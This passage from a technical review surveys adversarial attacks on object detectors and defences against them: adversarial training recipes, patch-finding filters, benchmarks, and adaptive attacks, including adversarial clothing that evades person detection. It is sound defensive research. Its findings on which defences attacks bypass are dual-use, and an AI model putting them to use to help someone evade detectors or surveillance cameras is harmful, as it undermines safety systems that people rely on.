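A program can make synthetic examples by repainting an object to match its background, but this may leave the object unrecognisable. *RealCamo* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the object and generates a new background around it, so the existing outline remains correct. It guides the image generator Stable Diffusion with the depth, edges and contrast of the original photograph, which keep the layout plausible, and with real camouflage images that have a similar texture.

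They trained a segmentation model, MVANet, on different sets of images and tested it on real photographs from COD10K:

| Training images | Structure measure | Weighted F |
|---|---|---|
| Standard real images | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| Generated around camouflaged objects | 0.896 | 0.818 |
| Generated around ordinary objects | 0.865 | 0.719 |

Synthetic images can thus help, but only if they start from suitable objects. Chen and colleagues suggest that images made from ordinary objects differ too much from real camouflage. For example, training a model on images of a bus surrounded by bus-coloured scenery may do little to help it find insects on leaves. Stein and colleagues had more success with ordinary photographs, but they added camouflage to the same types of vehicle they later used for testing.

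It is unclear whether the real images remained in the training set alongside the generated ones. If they did, part of the gain may come from having more images. Chen and colleagues also measured camouflage by comparing the distribution of pixel values in the object and the background. By this measure, the objects in their generated images were better camouflaged than those in the real ones. But the measure ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a matching texture and a random mixture of the same colours would score the same.

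### Computed attacks on camouflage models

Researchers have rarely tested these models against adversarial perturbations, and the closest evidence comes from related tasks. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) attacked the original SAM with PGD and similar methods and showed examples of the attacks clearly altering its masks of cars. *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* (2020) attacked models that find objects shared by a group of images. A perturbation computed in a single step lowered one model's average precision from 0.925 to 0.695, while the strongest random noise in the test lowered it only to 0.898.

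Camouflage models are probably at least as vulnerable as other object detectors, because they are built to respond to faint differences between pixels, and adversarial perturbations consist of such differences. Many also share public backbones such as ResNet-50 or DINOv2, which an attacker can use as a good substitute for the target model when computing the attack. The attacker could try to make the model output a blank mask or detect a false object in an empty scene. The original models in the OPC16K test already failed on empty scenes without an attack.

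Training on blurred and noisy images, as Sayem did, is unlikely to prevent this, because training with random noise gave almost no protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits.

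## Training detectors on attacked images

Adversarial training alternates between computing attacks on the detector and training it on the attacked images. Each round of attacks targets the latest version of the detector.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the loss small even after the worst allowed change to each image:

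min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its true boxes and labels, and δ any perturbation within the budget ε. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the program approximates it, usually with PGD. For each batch, it attacks the images and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Each update makes the old perturbations less effective, so the program has to keep computing new ones. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes about ten times as long as usual.

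A detector's loss has several parts, so designers must also decide which loss the attack should raise. Li and colleagues, whose comparison of backbones and heads appears above, write the main options as sums over the objects in an image, where c is an object's classification loss and b its box loss:

- combined loss: Σ (c + b)
- Zhang and Wang: Σ max(c, b)
- CWAT: Σ w · (c + b)

If a pedestrian has a classification loss of 2.0 and a box loss of 0.5, the combined attack is designed to raise both, while Zhang and Wang's attack focuses on the classification loss, which is larger. The formula is applied to each object separately, whereas Zhang and Wang chose between two complete perturbations.

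In a photograph of nine people and one dog, people supply nine tenths of the terms in the combined sum, so the attack mostly targets people. CWAT, a method from 2021, corrects for this imbalance through the weight w, which depends on how many objects of a class the image contains. If w were one divided by that number, people and dogs would count equally.

RobustDet, introduced in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), trains on attacked images and also changes the network. It adds a discriminator, a small network trained to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, and uses its output to process the two kinds differently. This is meant to let the detector learn from attacked images without losing accuracy on clean ones.

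### What smaller attack steps revealed

The studies that introduced these methods tested them with a single gradient step, or with PGD steps as large as the whole budget. If an attack starts from the original image with a budget of 8 and steps of 8, each colour value can only end up 8 below its original level, at that level, or 8 above it. Steps of 2 allow nine levels and let the attacker correct earlier moves. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes and found that steps of a quarter of the budget did the most damage.

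They then tested all the methods on PASCAL VOC with 20 such steps and a budget of 8. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under an attack on the classification loss.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Combined loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Zhang and Wang | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
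| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |

RobustDet's original paper reported a score of 41.5 under this kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested it with the published code and weights and the same attack budget, changing only the step size. They found that the discriminator recognised large perturbations but missed those built up from several small steps. The network then probably treated the attacked images as clean, which would explain why RobustDet did no better than an undefended detector. Its score of 75.4 on clean images is therefore not evidence that a detector can be made robust without losing accuracy.

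The three other methods give some protection, but they score about 20 points lower on clean images. Neither Zhang and Wang's loss nor CWAT's has a clear advantage over the combined loss. Zhang and Wang measured 29.1 for their method, compared with 19.6 here, but the step size may not explain the whole difference because Li and colleagues retrained the model. Attacks on the box loss did less damage. Under these attacks, the combined loss scored 40.3 on Faster R-CNN, and the three methods' other scores on the two detectors were between 37.7 and 39.8.

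Even the lower figures may overstate the detectors' robustness, because a better attack could reduce them further. Li and colleagues chose not to use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification.

### Starting from a robust backbone

All these methods started from backbones trained on clean images. Li and colleagues instead started from a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on attacked ImageNet images. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and ImageNet has far more images than detection datasets do. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, with the backbone's learning rate set to one tenth of the usual value. A lower learning rate makes each update to the weights smaller, which helps preserve what the backbone has learned.

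To save time, they used a method called FreeAT. In ordinary training, a backward pass through the network calculates how each weight affects the loss. The same pass can also calculate the effect of each pixel. FreeAT uses both results at once, updating the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it:

δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The program repeats this four times on each batch and carries δ over to the next batch. It makes only a quarter as many passes through the dataset, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

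With this recipe, Faster R-CNN scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack, up from 58.5 and 19.0. Li and colleagues also tested each of the recipe's changes separately. SGD and AdamW are two common algorithms for updating weights.

| Backbone at the start | Algorithm | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Trained on attacked images | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
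| Trained on attacked images | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Trained on attacked images | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Trained on attacked images | AdamW | Zero | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Trained on attacked images | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |

The backbone alone accounts for 10.0 of the 13.2 points gained under attack. But most of that gain disappears with AdamW at the full learning rate, presumably because training overwrites the robust features. Freezing the backbone works much better, and nearly as well as the full recipe.

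Repeating each batch more times in FreeAT raises the detector's score under attack but lowers it on clean images. With two repeats, the detector scored 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under attack, and with six it scored 64.7 and 31.1. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps scored 68.9 and 32.4, so FreeAT with six repeats did nearly as well under attack with much less compute.

Longer training doesn't make up for the lack of a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues started from a backbone pre-trained on clean images and trained for ten times as long, robustness levelled off well below what the new recipe achieved. Pre-training on attacked images takes three or four times as much computation as ordinary pre-training, but developers can download backbones already trained this way.

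### The cost in clean accuracy

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with a budget of 4, half what they used on PASCAL VOC. Each cell gives AP50 on clean images, then under attack.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Attacked images, clean backbone | Attacked images, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
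| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone improves both scores, but the detectors still lose 13 to 14 points on clean images, which is a large loss for a camera that is rarely attacked. Attacks also remove about half of the detectors' remaining accuracy, even though the changes to the image are too small for most people to notice.

Better backbones reduce the loss of clean-image accuracy that comes with robustness. With ConvNeXt, Faster R-CNN's scores rose to 55.4 on clean images and 32.4 under attack. Part of the clean-image improvement comes from ConvNeXt being a stronger network, so robustness lowers the clean score by more than the gap between 55.4 and the ordinary ResNet-50 model's 62.2. The quality of the pre-training also mattered. A detector built on an alternative ConvNeXt, which classified 44.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly instead of 48.8%,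 scored 29.8 under attack.

Li and colleagues then moved computation from the head to the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt and narrowing the head of Faster R-CNN from 256 channels to 192. The scores rose only a little, to 56.5 and 33.3, but clean accuracy did not fall and the detector ran slightly faster.

### Training on a fixed mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They computed attacked copies of the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images in advance, using undefended detectors, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 on these copies for 50 epochs. The mAP results below include YOLOv3 without fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on clean images. The CAA and EBAD attacks mainly change the predicted labels, while OSFD, computed here on YOLOv3, also disrupts the predicted boxes.

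| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further images | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on one attack gives incomplete protection against the others. The model trained on OSFD is weakest against strong EBAD attacks, and the model trained on EBAD is weakest against OSFD. A model trained on a mixture of attacks nearly matches the better single-attack model in both cases and loses only 2.8 points on clean images. Mixing attacks in the same proportions also helps Faster R-CNN, which scores 62.1 against EBAD, compared with 51.5 when trained on OSFD alone. Its score on clean images is 74.3, down from 79.3 originally.

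Replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones reduced robustness far more than it improved accuracy on clean images. When only a quarter of the training images had CAA perturbations, YOLOv3 scored 2.0 points higher on clean images than when trained on attacked images alone, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

Winter and colleagues' scores near 70 under attack are not comparable with the 32.2 that Li and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues computed each attack on the hardened detector itself, while Winter and colleagues reused the set of attacks from their benchmark of undefended models and do not report recomputing the attacks for the hardened detectors.

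The scores also suggest that the evaluation reused images made to attack the old weights. Fine-tuning on clean photographs alone raised YOLOv3's score against the weaker EBAD attack (ε = 10) from 22.0 to 48.7, which would make sense if the perturbations were fitted to the weights before fine-tuning changed them. The model trained on OSFD also scored slightly higher on images attacked with the weaker version of CAA (ε = 10) than on clean images, 73.9 against 73.5. An attacker with access to the hardened weights would be unlikely to produce images that improve the detector's score.

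The experiment is therefore best read as a test of whether attacks computed on the original model transfer to the hardened one. This matters because a company might fine-tune a public YOLO model and keep the new weights secret. Training on a mixture would probably stop an attacker who uses only the public model. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the attacker obtained the new weights, or hardened a copy of the public model in the same way and computed the attack on that copy.

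### Patches and textures together

Training on faint perturbations doesn't directly prepare a detector for a patch with strong colours, and training on patches raises the question of where to put them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined both kinds of attack. For each object in a training image, their method does the following:

1. With a probability of 50%, it picks a square at random near the centre of the object's box. The side of the square is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, or about 63 pixels for a box of 100 by 200.
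2. It divides the square into 64 pieces and calculates how strongly the pixels in each piece affect the loss.
3. It attacks the 32 most influential pieces, changing colour values by up to 64 out of 255.

Placing the patch at a random position keeps the detector from using it to work out where the box should be. The method also adds a perturbation of at most 4 over the whole image. Li, Zhu and colleagues started from a robust backbone and used FreeAT, which again kept the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

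They trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested how well it found people. They computed every pattern against the defended detector, and put the two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, on a rendered 3D figure. The table gives AP50.

| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered figures | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and Wang | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
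| Recipe of Li and colleagues | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues' training recipe uses no patches, yet it raised the score against AdvTexture from almost nothing to 30.5. PBCAT roughly doubled that score, even though it was not trained on such textures. The comparison also included ten defences that did not use adversarial training, most of which filter or remove suspected patches. None of them scored above 6.0 against either clothing pattern.

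A detector trained only with square patches scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than the undefended one, and 1.6 against AdvTexture. Adding the faint perturbation raised these scores to 72.8 and 24.9. Selecting the most influential pieces raised them again, to 77.6 and 63.3 (the paper gives both 63.3 and 60.2 for AdvTexture). When the researchers chose half of the pieces at random instead, the score against AdvTexture was only 14.2. In a version with 16 pieces, doubling the side of the square patch lowered the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because such a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

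The scores varied widely across detectors and attacks, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work on another detector. FCOS scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR scored 16.8 and 56.8. Against AdvPatch, FCOS improved only from 53.9 to 58.0. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test a YOLO model.

The 0.8-point loss on clean photographs is also a poor guide to the loss on clean images in general. Those photographs come from INRIA Person, where people are easy to find and an ordinary detector already scores close to 100. The recipe of Li and colleagues lowered the score by only 0.3 points on the same test, but it lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 12.9 points across the 80 classes of COCO.

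The real-world evidence consists of four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The detector trained with PBCAT found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them. The designers of the clothes made the videos before PBCAT existed, so the videos don't test clothing designed to defeat it.

### Repeated rounds of patch and retraining

After a developer hardens a detector, an attacker can compute a new patch for it, and the developer can train again. Bayer, Becker and colleagues ran five such rounds with a medium-sized YOLOv10. In each round they computed one or three new patches on the latest detector, then trained a detector for 100 epochs with those patches pasted onto people in COCO images. In half of the experiments they also kept the patches from all earlier rounds in the training data.

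They pasted a patch onto each person with only 25% probability. If nearly everyone in the training images wore a patch, the detector might learn to treat the patch as part of a person and report people wherever a patch appeared. Image-wide perturbations carry less of this risk, which may be why Winter and colleagues could train on attacked images alone.

On clean images, the strict AP for people hardly changed, from 59 before the first round to 58 or 59 afterwards. Plain grey squares lowered the original detector's score to 52, so Bayer and colleagues measured how much further the computed patches lowered it. When each round used one new patch and no earlier ones, the extra loss averaged 10 points over all combinations of detector and patch, with a maximum of 16. Since the test put patches on only about half of the people, the loss for those people must have been greater.

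Detectors trained on three new patches per round resisted recent patches better but lost some of their resistance to older ones. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss, but new patches still lowered accuracy more than grey squares did. Five rounds were too few to show whether the contest between patches and detectors would ever stabilize. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute on an RTX 4090 graphics card, which made further rounds slow.

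Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches. Their results support this for training on small, fixed collections. The largest collection held 15 patches after five rounds, and a detector can learn to recognise 15 patterns without learning to ignore patterns in general. In the min-max procedure and in PBCAT, the attack instead changes with every update of the weights. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, since PBCAT scores 77.6 against AdvPatch and 95.4 on clean images.

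### When there are only a few hundred images

Adversarial training needs many images, but a team that watches one street from above may have only a few hundred with labels. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, had 780 training images of such a street and 63 test images. They tried adversarial fine-tuning on a YOLOv3 model and found it unstable, with bad results in every test. ARMOR therefore uses no computed attacks in training. It has three phases:

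1. ordinary fine-tuning on the street images;
2. training on images in which everything outside the cars' boxes is black and each car carries a patch of random pixels;
3. training on a mixture of these images and the originals.

The black background forces the detector to rely on the cars themselves, and the random patches get it used to cars that are partly covered. The third phase is necessary because a detector that has seen only black backgrounds tends to report anything that isn't black. After the second phase, AP on clean images had fallen to 64 because of false detections, and the third phase restored it to 100.

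The main measure was the average confidence score on cars with a patch on the roof. The attacker computed the patch either on the original model or with full knowledge of the defended one:

| Detector | No patch | Patch for the original model | Patch for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The random patches alone raised confidence under the adaptive attack only from 0.14 to 0.25. Adding the phase with black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. When Wang, Lau and colleagues varied the adaptive attack, the most effective version started from a random pattern and lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48. This is just below the 0.50 threshold they treat as standard, but above the Ultralytics default of 0.25.

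However, the two detectors had similar average precision under the adaptive patch, 95 for the fine-tuned detector and 97 for ARMOR. The patch had lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence scores for cars, but nearly all of them were still higher than its scores for anything else. On this street, a much lower confidence threshold might therefore have recovered most of the cars without any special training. Lowering the threshold would be riskier at a site with more objects that resemble cars. The test images also come from the end of the same video as the training images, so they are an easy test of false alarms.

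On a second dataset of 541 drone images of a car park, confidence under the adaptive attack was 0.71 with ARMOR and 0.43 with ordinary fine-tuning. ARMOR also worked against printed patches on real car roofs, where confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.01 with the original model. However, the attacker had computed these patches without knowing of the defence.

ARMOR's drawback was larger under motion blur. On blurred images of cars without patches, its average confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. Printed patches lowered ARMOR's score to 0.59 and the fine-tuned detector's to 0.23. ARMOR was still the better choice under attack, but a drone that often takes blurred pictures would detect ordinary cars with much less confidence if it used ARMOR.

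## Finding and removing patches

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. Many other defences instead use a separate program to find the patch in each image and cover it before passing the image to the detector. A company can add such a program to an existing system without retraining the detector. But the program can recognise an unfamiliar patch only by some property that distinguishes patches from ordinary objects such as shirts, signs and leaves, and an attacker who knows that property can try to design a patch without it.

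### Strong gradients and high entropy

Most patches contain abrupt changes of brightness. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this to protect image classifiers. Their method, LGS, has four steps:

1. It measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and scales the results to run from 0 to 1.
2. It divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels.
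3. It keeps the measurements only in blocks where they average more than 0.1, and sets the rest to 0.
4. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − 2.3 · g, where g is the remaining measurement, and turns negative results into 0.

At a normalised image gradient of g = 0.3, local gradients smoothing (LGS) reduces a pixel's brightness from 200 to 62, and above about g = 0.43 it turns the pixel black. On ImageNet photographs, a patch covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. Naseer and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which runs the filter normally but computes loss gradients as if the filter left the image unchanged. This attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defence.

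LGS did much worse on a detector. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) put 100-by-100-pixel patches on COCO images, which lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 49.0 to 14.4. LGS raised it to 35.2 when the attacker did not account for the filter, but only to 15.9 under the same kind of adaptive attack.

Jedi, a method by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, looks for high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels in a small window are:

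H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of pixels with a given brightness. A window of a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one with 16 equally common shades has an entropy of 4. In a comparison of small image areas, the mean entropy of patches was at least about 30% higher than that of natural photographs, though the ranges overlapped.

Because of this overlap, no single threshold suits both a clear sky and a forest. *Saliuitl* (2025) lists reliance on fixed thresholds as a major shortcoming of earlier patch defences. Jedi adjusts its threshold to each image:

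threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the entropy of clean images, w₁ sets how cautious the defence is, and w₂ depends on the current image. Jedi then discards scattered windows, which usually lie along natural edges. A small network trained on patch shapes completes the patch's outline, and Jedi fills it with colours from the surrounding pixels.

On indoor images, Jedi located 93.5% of ordinary patches and LGS located 57.3%. LGS did better on street photographs with natural-looking patches, locating 73.1% compared with Jedi's 38.8%. Tarchoun and colleagues nevertheless report that Jedi restored up to 76% of the detections that such patches had suppressed, so a defence may not need to locate a patch accurately to disable it.

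### Models trained to recognise patches

A program can also learn from examples what patches look like. Liu and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 55,000 attacked images to mark every pixel in a patch. They then attacked this network and trained it on the results. Their defence, SAC, blacks out the marked pixels.

The network may miss part of a patch, so SAC also completes the shape. It considers every possible square of side s and keeps those that satisfy

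(pixels where the mask and the square differ) / s² ≤ γ

If γ is 0.2, a square of 100 by 100 pixels qualifies if the mask differs from it in at most 2,000 pixels. SAC covers every qualifying square, so it is guaranteed to cover the true patch completely if that patch qualifies. The guarantee applies only to this step, because an attacker who fools the network badly enough can keep the true patch from qualifying.

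In the test where LGS fell to 15.9, SAC scored 45.0 under the ordinary attack and 44.0 under the adaptive one. Most of this resistance came from training on attacks against the segmentation network. With neither that training nor shape completion, SAC scored 18.7 under the adaptive attack.

NAPGuard uses a detector trained to draw boxes around patches, including natural-looking ones. Ad-YOLO adds "adversarial patch" as a class to YOLOv2, so one network can detect both the patch and the person behind it. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, extended this idea to YOLOv5x. They trained their model, Ad_YOLO+, on COCO and on drone images with patches covering 30% of each object's box.

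In a simulated tracking task, Ad_YOLO+ scored an AP50 of 71.4 on the targets, and an ordinary YOLOv5s scored 8.8. Ad_YOLO+ is built on YOLOv5x, a much larger model than YOLOv5s, so the added class may not account for the whole difference. Gu and colleagues call their attack adaptive because the patch follows the target's size and position from frame to frame. They describe computing the patches on ordinary YOLOv5 models, and such patches are an easier test for Ad_YOLO+ than patches computed against it.

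### Mismatch, reconstruction and large features

PAD needs no examples of patches. It looks for areas that have little in common with their surroundings, which it measures by mutual information:

I(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

If two neighbouring areas have entropies of 4 bits each and a joint entropy of 7 bits, they share 1 bit of information. PAD combines this shared information with a second score, based on how areas respond to image compression, and uses the segmentation model SAM to outline the suspicious areas. Joint entropy is slow to compute because it involves pairs of brightness values, and 256 levels make 65,536 possible pairs.

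NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, trained to reconstruct only clean images. It splits each new image into blocks, reconstructs them, and covers those it reconstructs poorly. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model with one prompt for locating the patch and another for restoring the image in its place.

Feature norm clipping works inside the detector. At each position in a feature grid, the network has a list of numbers, f, and patches tend to make the length of this list, ‖f‖, unusually large. The defence sets a limit c:

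f ← f · min(1, c / ‖f‖)

With a length limit of 5, the features (6, 8), whose length is 10, become (3, 4). Their proportions stay the same, but they have less influence on later layers.

### Eleven defences on the same images

The 2025 benchmark by Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared most of these methods under the same conditions. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The attacks produced 94 patches, and the researchers pasted each one into 1,000 photographs to make APDE, a dataset of 94,000 images.

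The table gives AP50 for people, averaged over the detectors. The lowest score is for the worst combination of detector and attack. The table leaves out two certified defences, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately under narrower assumptions. Zmask, like feature norm clipping, looks for unusually strong features.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest | Time per image |
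|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

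The top three methods have nearly the same mean score, but NutNet has the best worst-case score and is by far the fastest. Even so, it takes 0.07 seconds per image, or about 14 images a second, and PAD is too slow for live video. DIFFender's low score is less certain than the others because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it.

NutNet also has an exception in YOLOv7, the detector that resisted the patches best without a defence. NutNet lowered its mean score under attack from 65.1 to 63.7, probably by impairing normal detection, since it also lowered the score on clean images from 95.6 to 87.2. The original NutNet covers patches in medium grey, the shade to which Bayer, Münch and colleagues found detectors unusually sensitive. Zheng and colleagues found that black works better.

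How accurately a defence located patches was a poor predictor of how well it restored detections. On AdvPatch, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 65% with the true patches and NutNet's only 21%, yet the detectors scored 74.4 with NAPGuard and 72.3 with NutNet. Covering part of a patch can be enough to disrupt its pattern, and covering background by mistake does little harm if no person stands there. Developers who measure only how well a defence finds patches may therefore choose the wrong one.

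The ranking of defenses was similar for patches that make detectors report people who aren't there. PAD and NutNet removed every false detection caused by one such patch on six detectors. Ad-YOLO slightly increased the number of false detections on most of the six detectors because it often labelled the patch as a person.

### Natural-looking patches and retraining

NAPGuard raised AP50 by 40.5 points against AdvPatch, but by only 7.8 and 2.8 points against the dog pictures of GNAP and DM-NAP. Because the dog pictures do less damage, the share of the loss recovered is a fairer measure. Relative to the average clean score of 92.7, NAPGuard recovered about 69% of the loss from AdvPatch, 40% from GNAP and 13% from DM-NAP. PAD recovered 59%, 50% and 62%. PAD's better results on the dog pictures make sense, because a dog pasted on someone's chest doesn't match its surroundings even if it looks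 unlike the patches in a training set.

Researchers had commonly assumed that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because their fine detail is closer to that of ordinary scenes. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and garish patches. A measure of overall image similarity did separate the two groups, and garish patches from different methods resembled one another more than they resembled the dog patches. They conclude that trained defences struggle with natural-looking patches because their training sets contain too few of them.

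Retraining supports that explanation. After training on APDE, NAPGuard's score against one of the dog pictures rose from 71.4 to 85.7. Tests on patches from methods left out of the training set are more informative. The table shows AP50 before and after retraining, against AdvCloak (Wu and colleagues) and AdvTshirt (Xu and colleagues).

| Defence | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
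| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.1 points across all their retraining tests. SAC's 67-point rise on AdvCloak accounts for about a fifth of the total gain, and without it the average is 12.5. Retraining SAC on GAP, an older dataset with 25 patches to APDE's 94, still raised its AdvCloak score to 63.2, so APDE's size was not essential to the rise. The source of the patches matters, since retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, a small collection of photographed patches, lowered its AdvCloak score from 52.2 to 43.9.

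### Printed patches in front of a camera

Zheng and colleagues tested the defences physically with 30 patches and 540 frames, taken with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five strengths of light. Detection improved with distance, from an AP of about 60 to about 85, because the patches lost their effect. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with scores 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

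Methods that did well on digital images generally did well here too, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It found the patches but also covered people it mistook for patches. Methods that look for mismatches are prone to this error because a person in bright clothes may also differ sharply from the surroundings.

### Attackers who know the defence

The benchmark patches discussed so far were computed without regard to the defences. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, repeating published ones for five defences and designing their own for the rest. These attacks left PAD largely unaffected, and DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi resisted them relatively well. They easily bypassed SAC and weakened LGS, NutNet and the other trained patch finders.

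The researchers offer three explanations. An attacker can beat LGS by making the patch smoother. Zmask and Jedi are harder to beat because evading them means suppressing the strong features or high entropy that help a patch to work. Tarchoun and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Jedi, finding that patches with limited entropy escaped detection but lost much of their effect. PAD and DIFFender were difficult to beat because SAM's complexity and the diffusion model's randomness make useful gradients hard to compute.

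The explanation for PAD and DIFFender gives less reason to trust them, because a failed search for a patch doesn't show that none exists. Against PAD, the researchers could not compute gradients through SAM, so they only required the patch to match its surroundings. Against DIFFender, an attacker with enough computing power could average over many random runs, much as designers of printed patches average over angles and lighting.

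The SAC result contradicts that of Liu and colleagues, who measured a loss of only one point. They used a new square patch for each image, placed at a random position, whereas the benchmark used universal patches placed on people. SAC's network may recognise the first type, which it was trained on, much more reliably.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran another set of adaptive tests in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. The table shows AP50 for people on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover all the clothes of a rendered figure.

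| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 24.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 57.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Jedi again did comparatively well against a small patch. But the attacks on Jedi and SAC computed gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged, so the gradients gave the attacker no direct information about how to hide the patch from the defence. Better attacks might lower both defences' scores. Every defence in the table was almost useless against adversarial clothing, even with these attacks.

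### One set of clothes against nine defences

The size of the pattern explains part of that failure. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested feature norm clipping with patches of different sizes. At the usual size, Faster R-CNN scored 37.3 without the defence and at least 53 with it, even under an adaptive attack. When the sides of the patch were 1.5 times as long, the adaptive attack worked as well as if there were no defence.

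A patterned shirt and trousers cover far more of the body. The researchers made one set of clothes and filmed two people turning around in it. They counted the attack as successful when Faster R-CNN returned no sufficiently accurate "person" box with a confidence above 0.5. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, both for this set and for clothes designed only for the undefended detector. IDBD combines entropy with gradients, UDF adds a trained frame around the image, and APE limits unusual features in suspicious areas.

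| Defence | Clothes for the undefended detector | Single set for several defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
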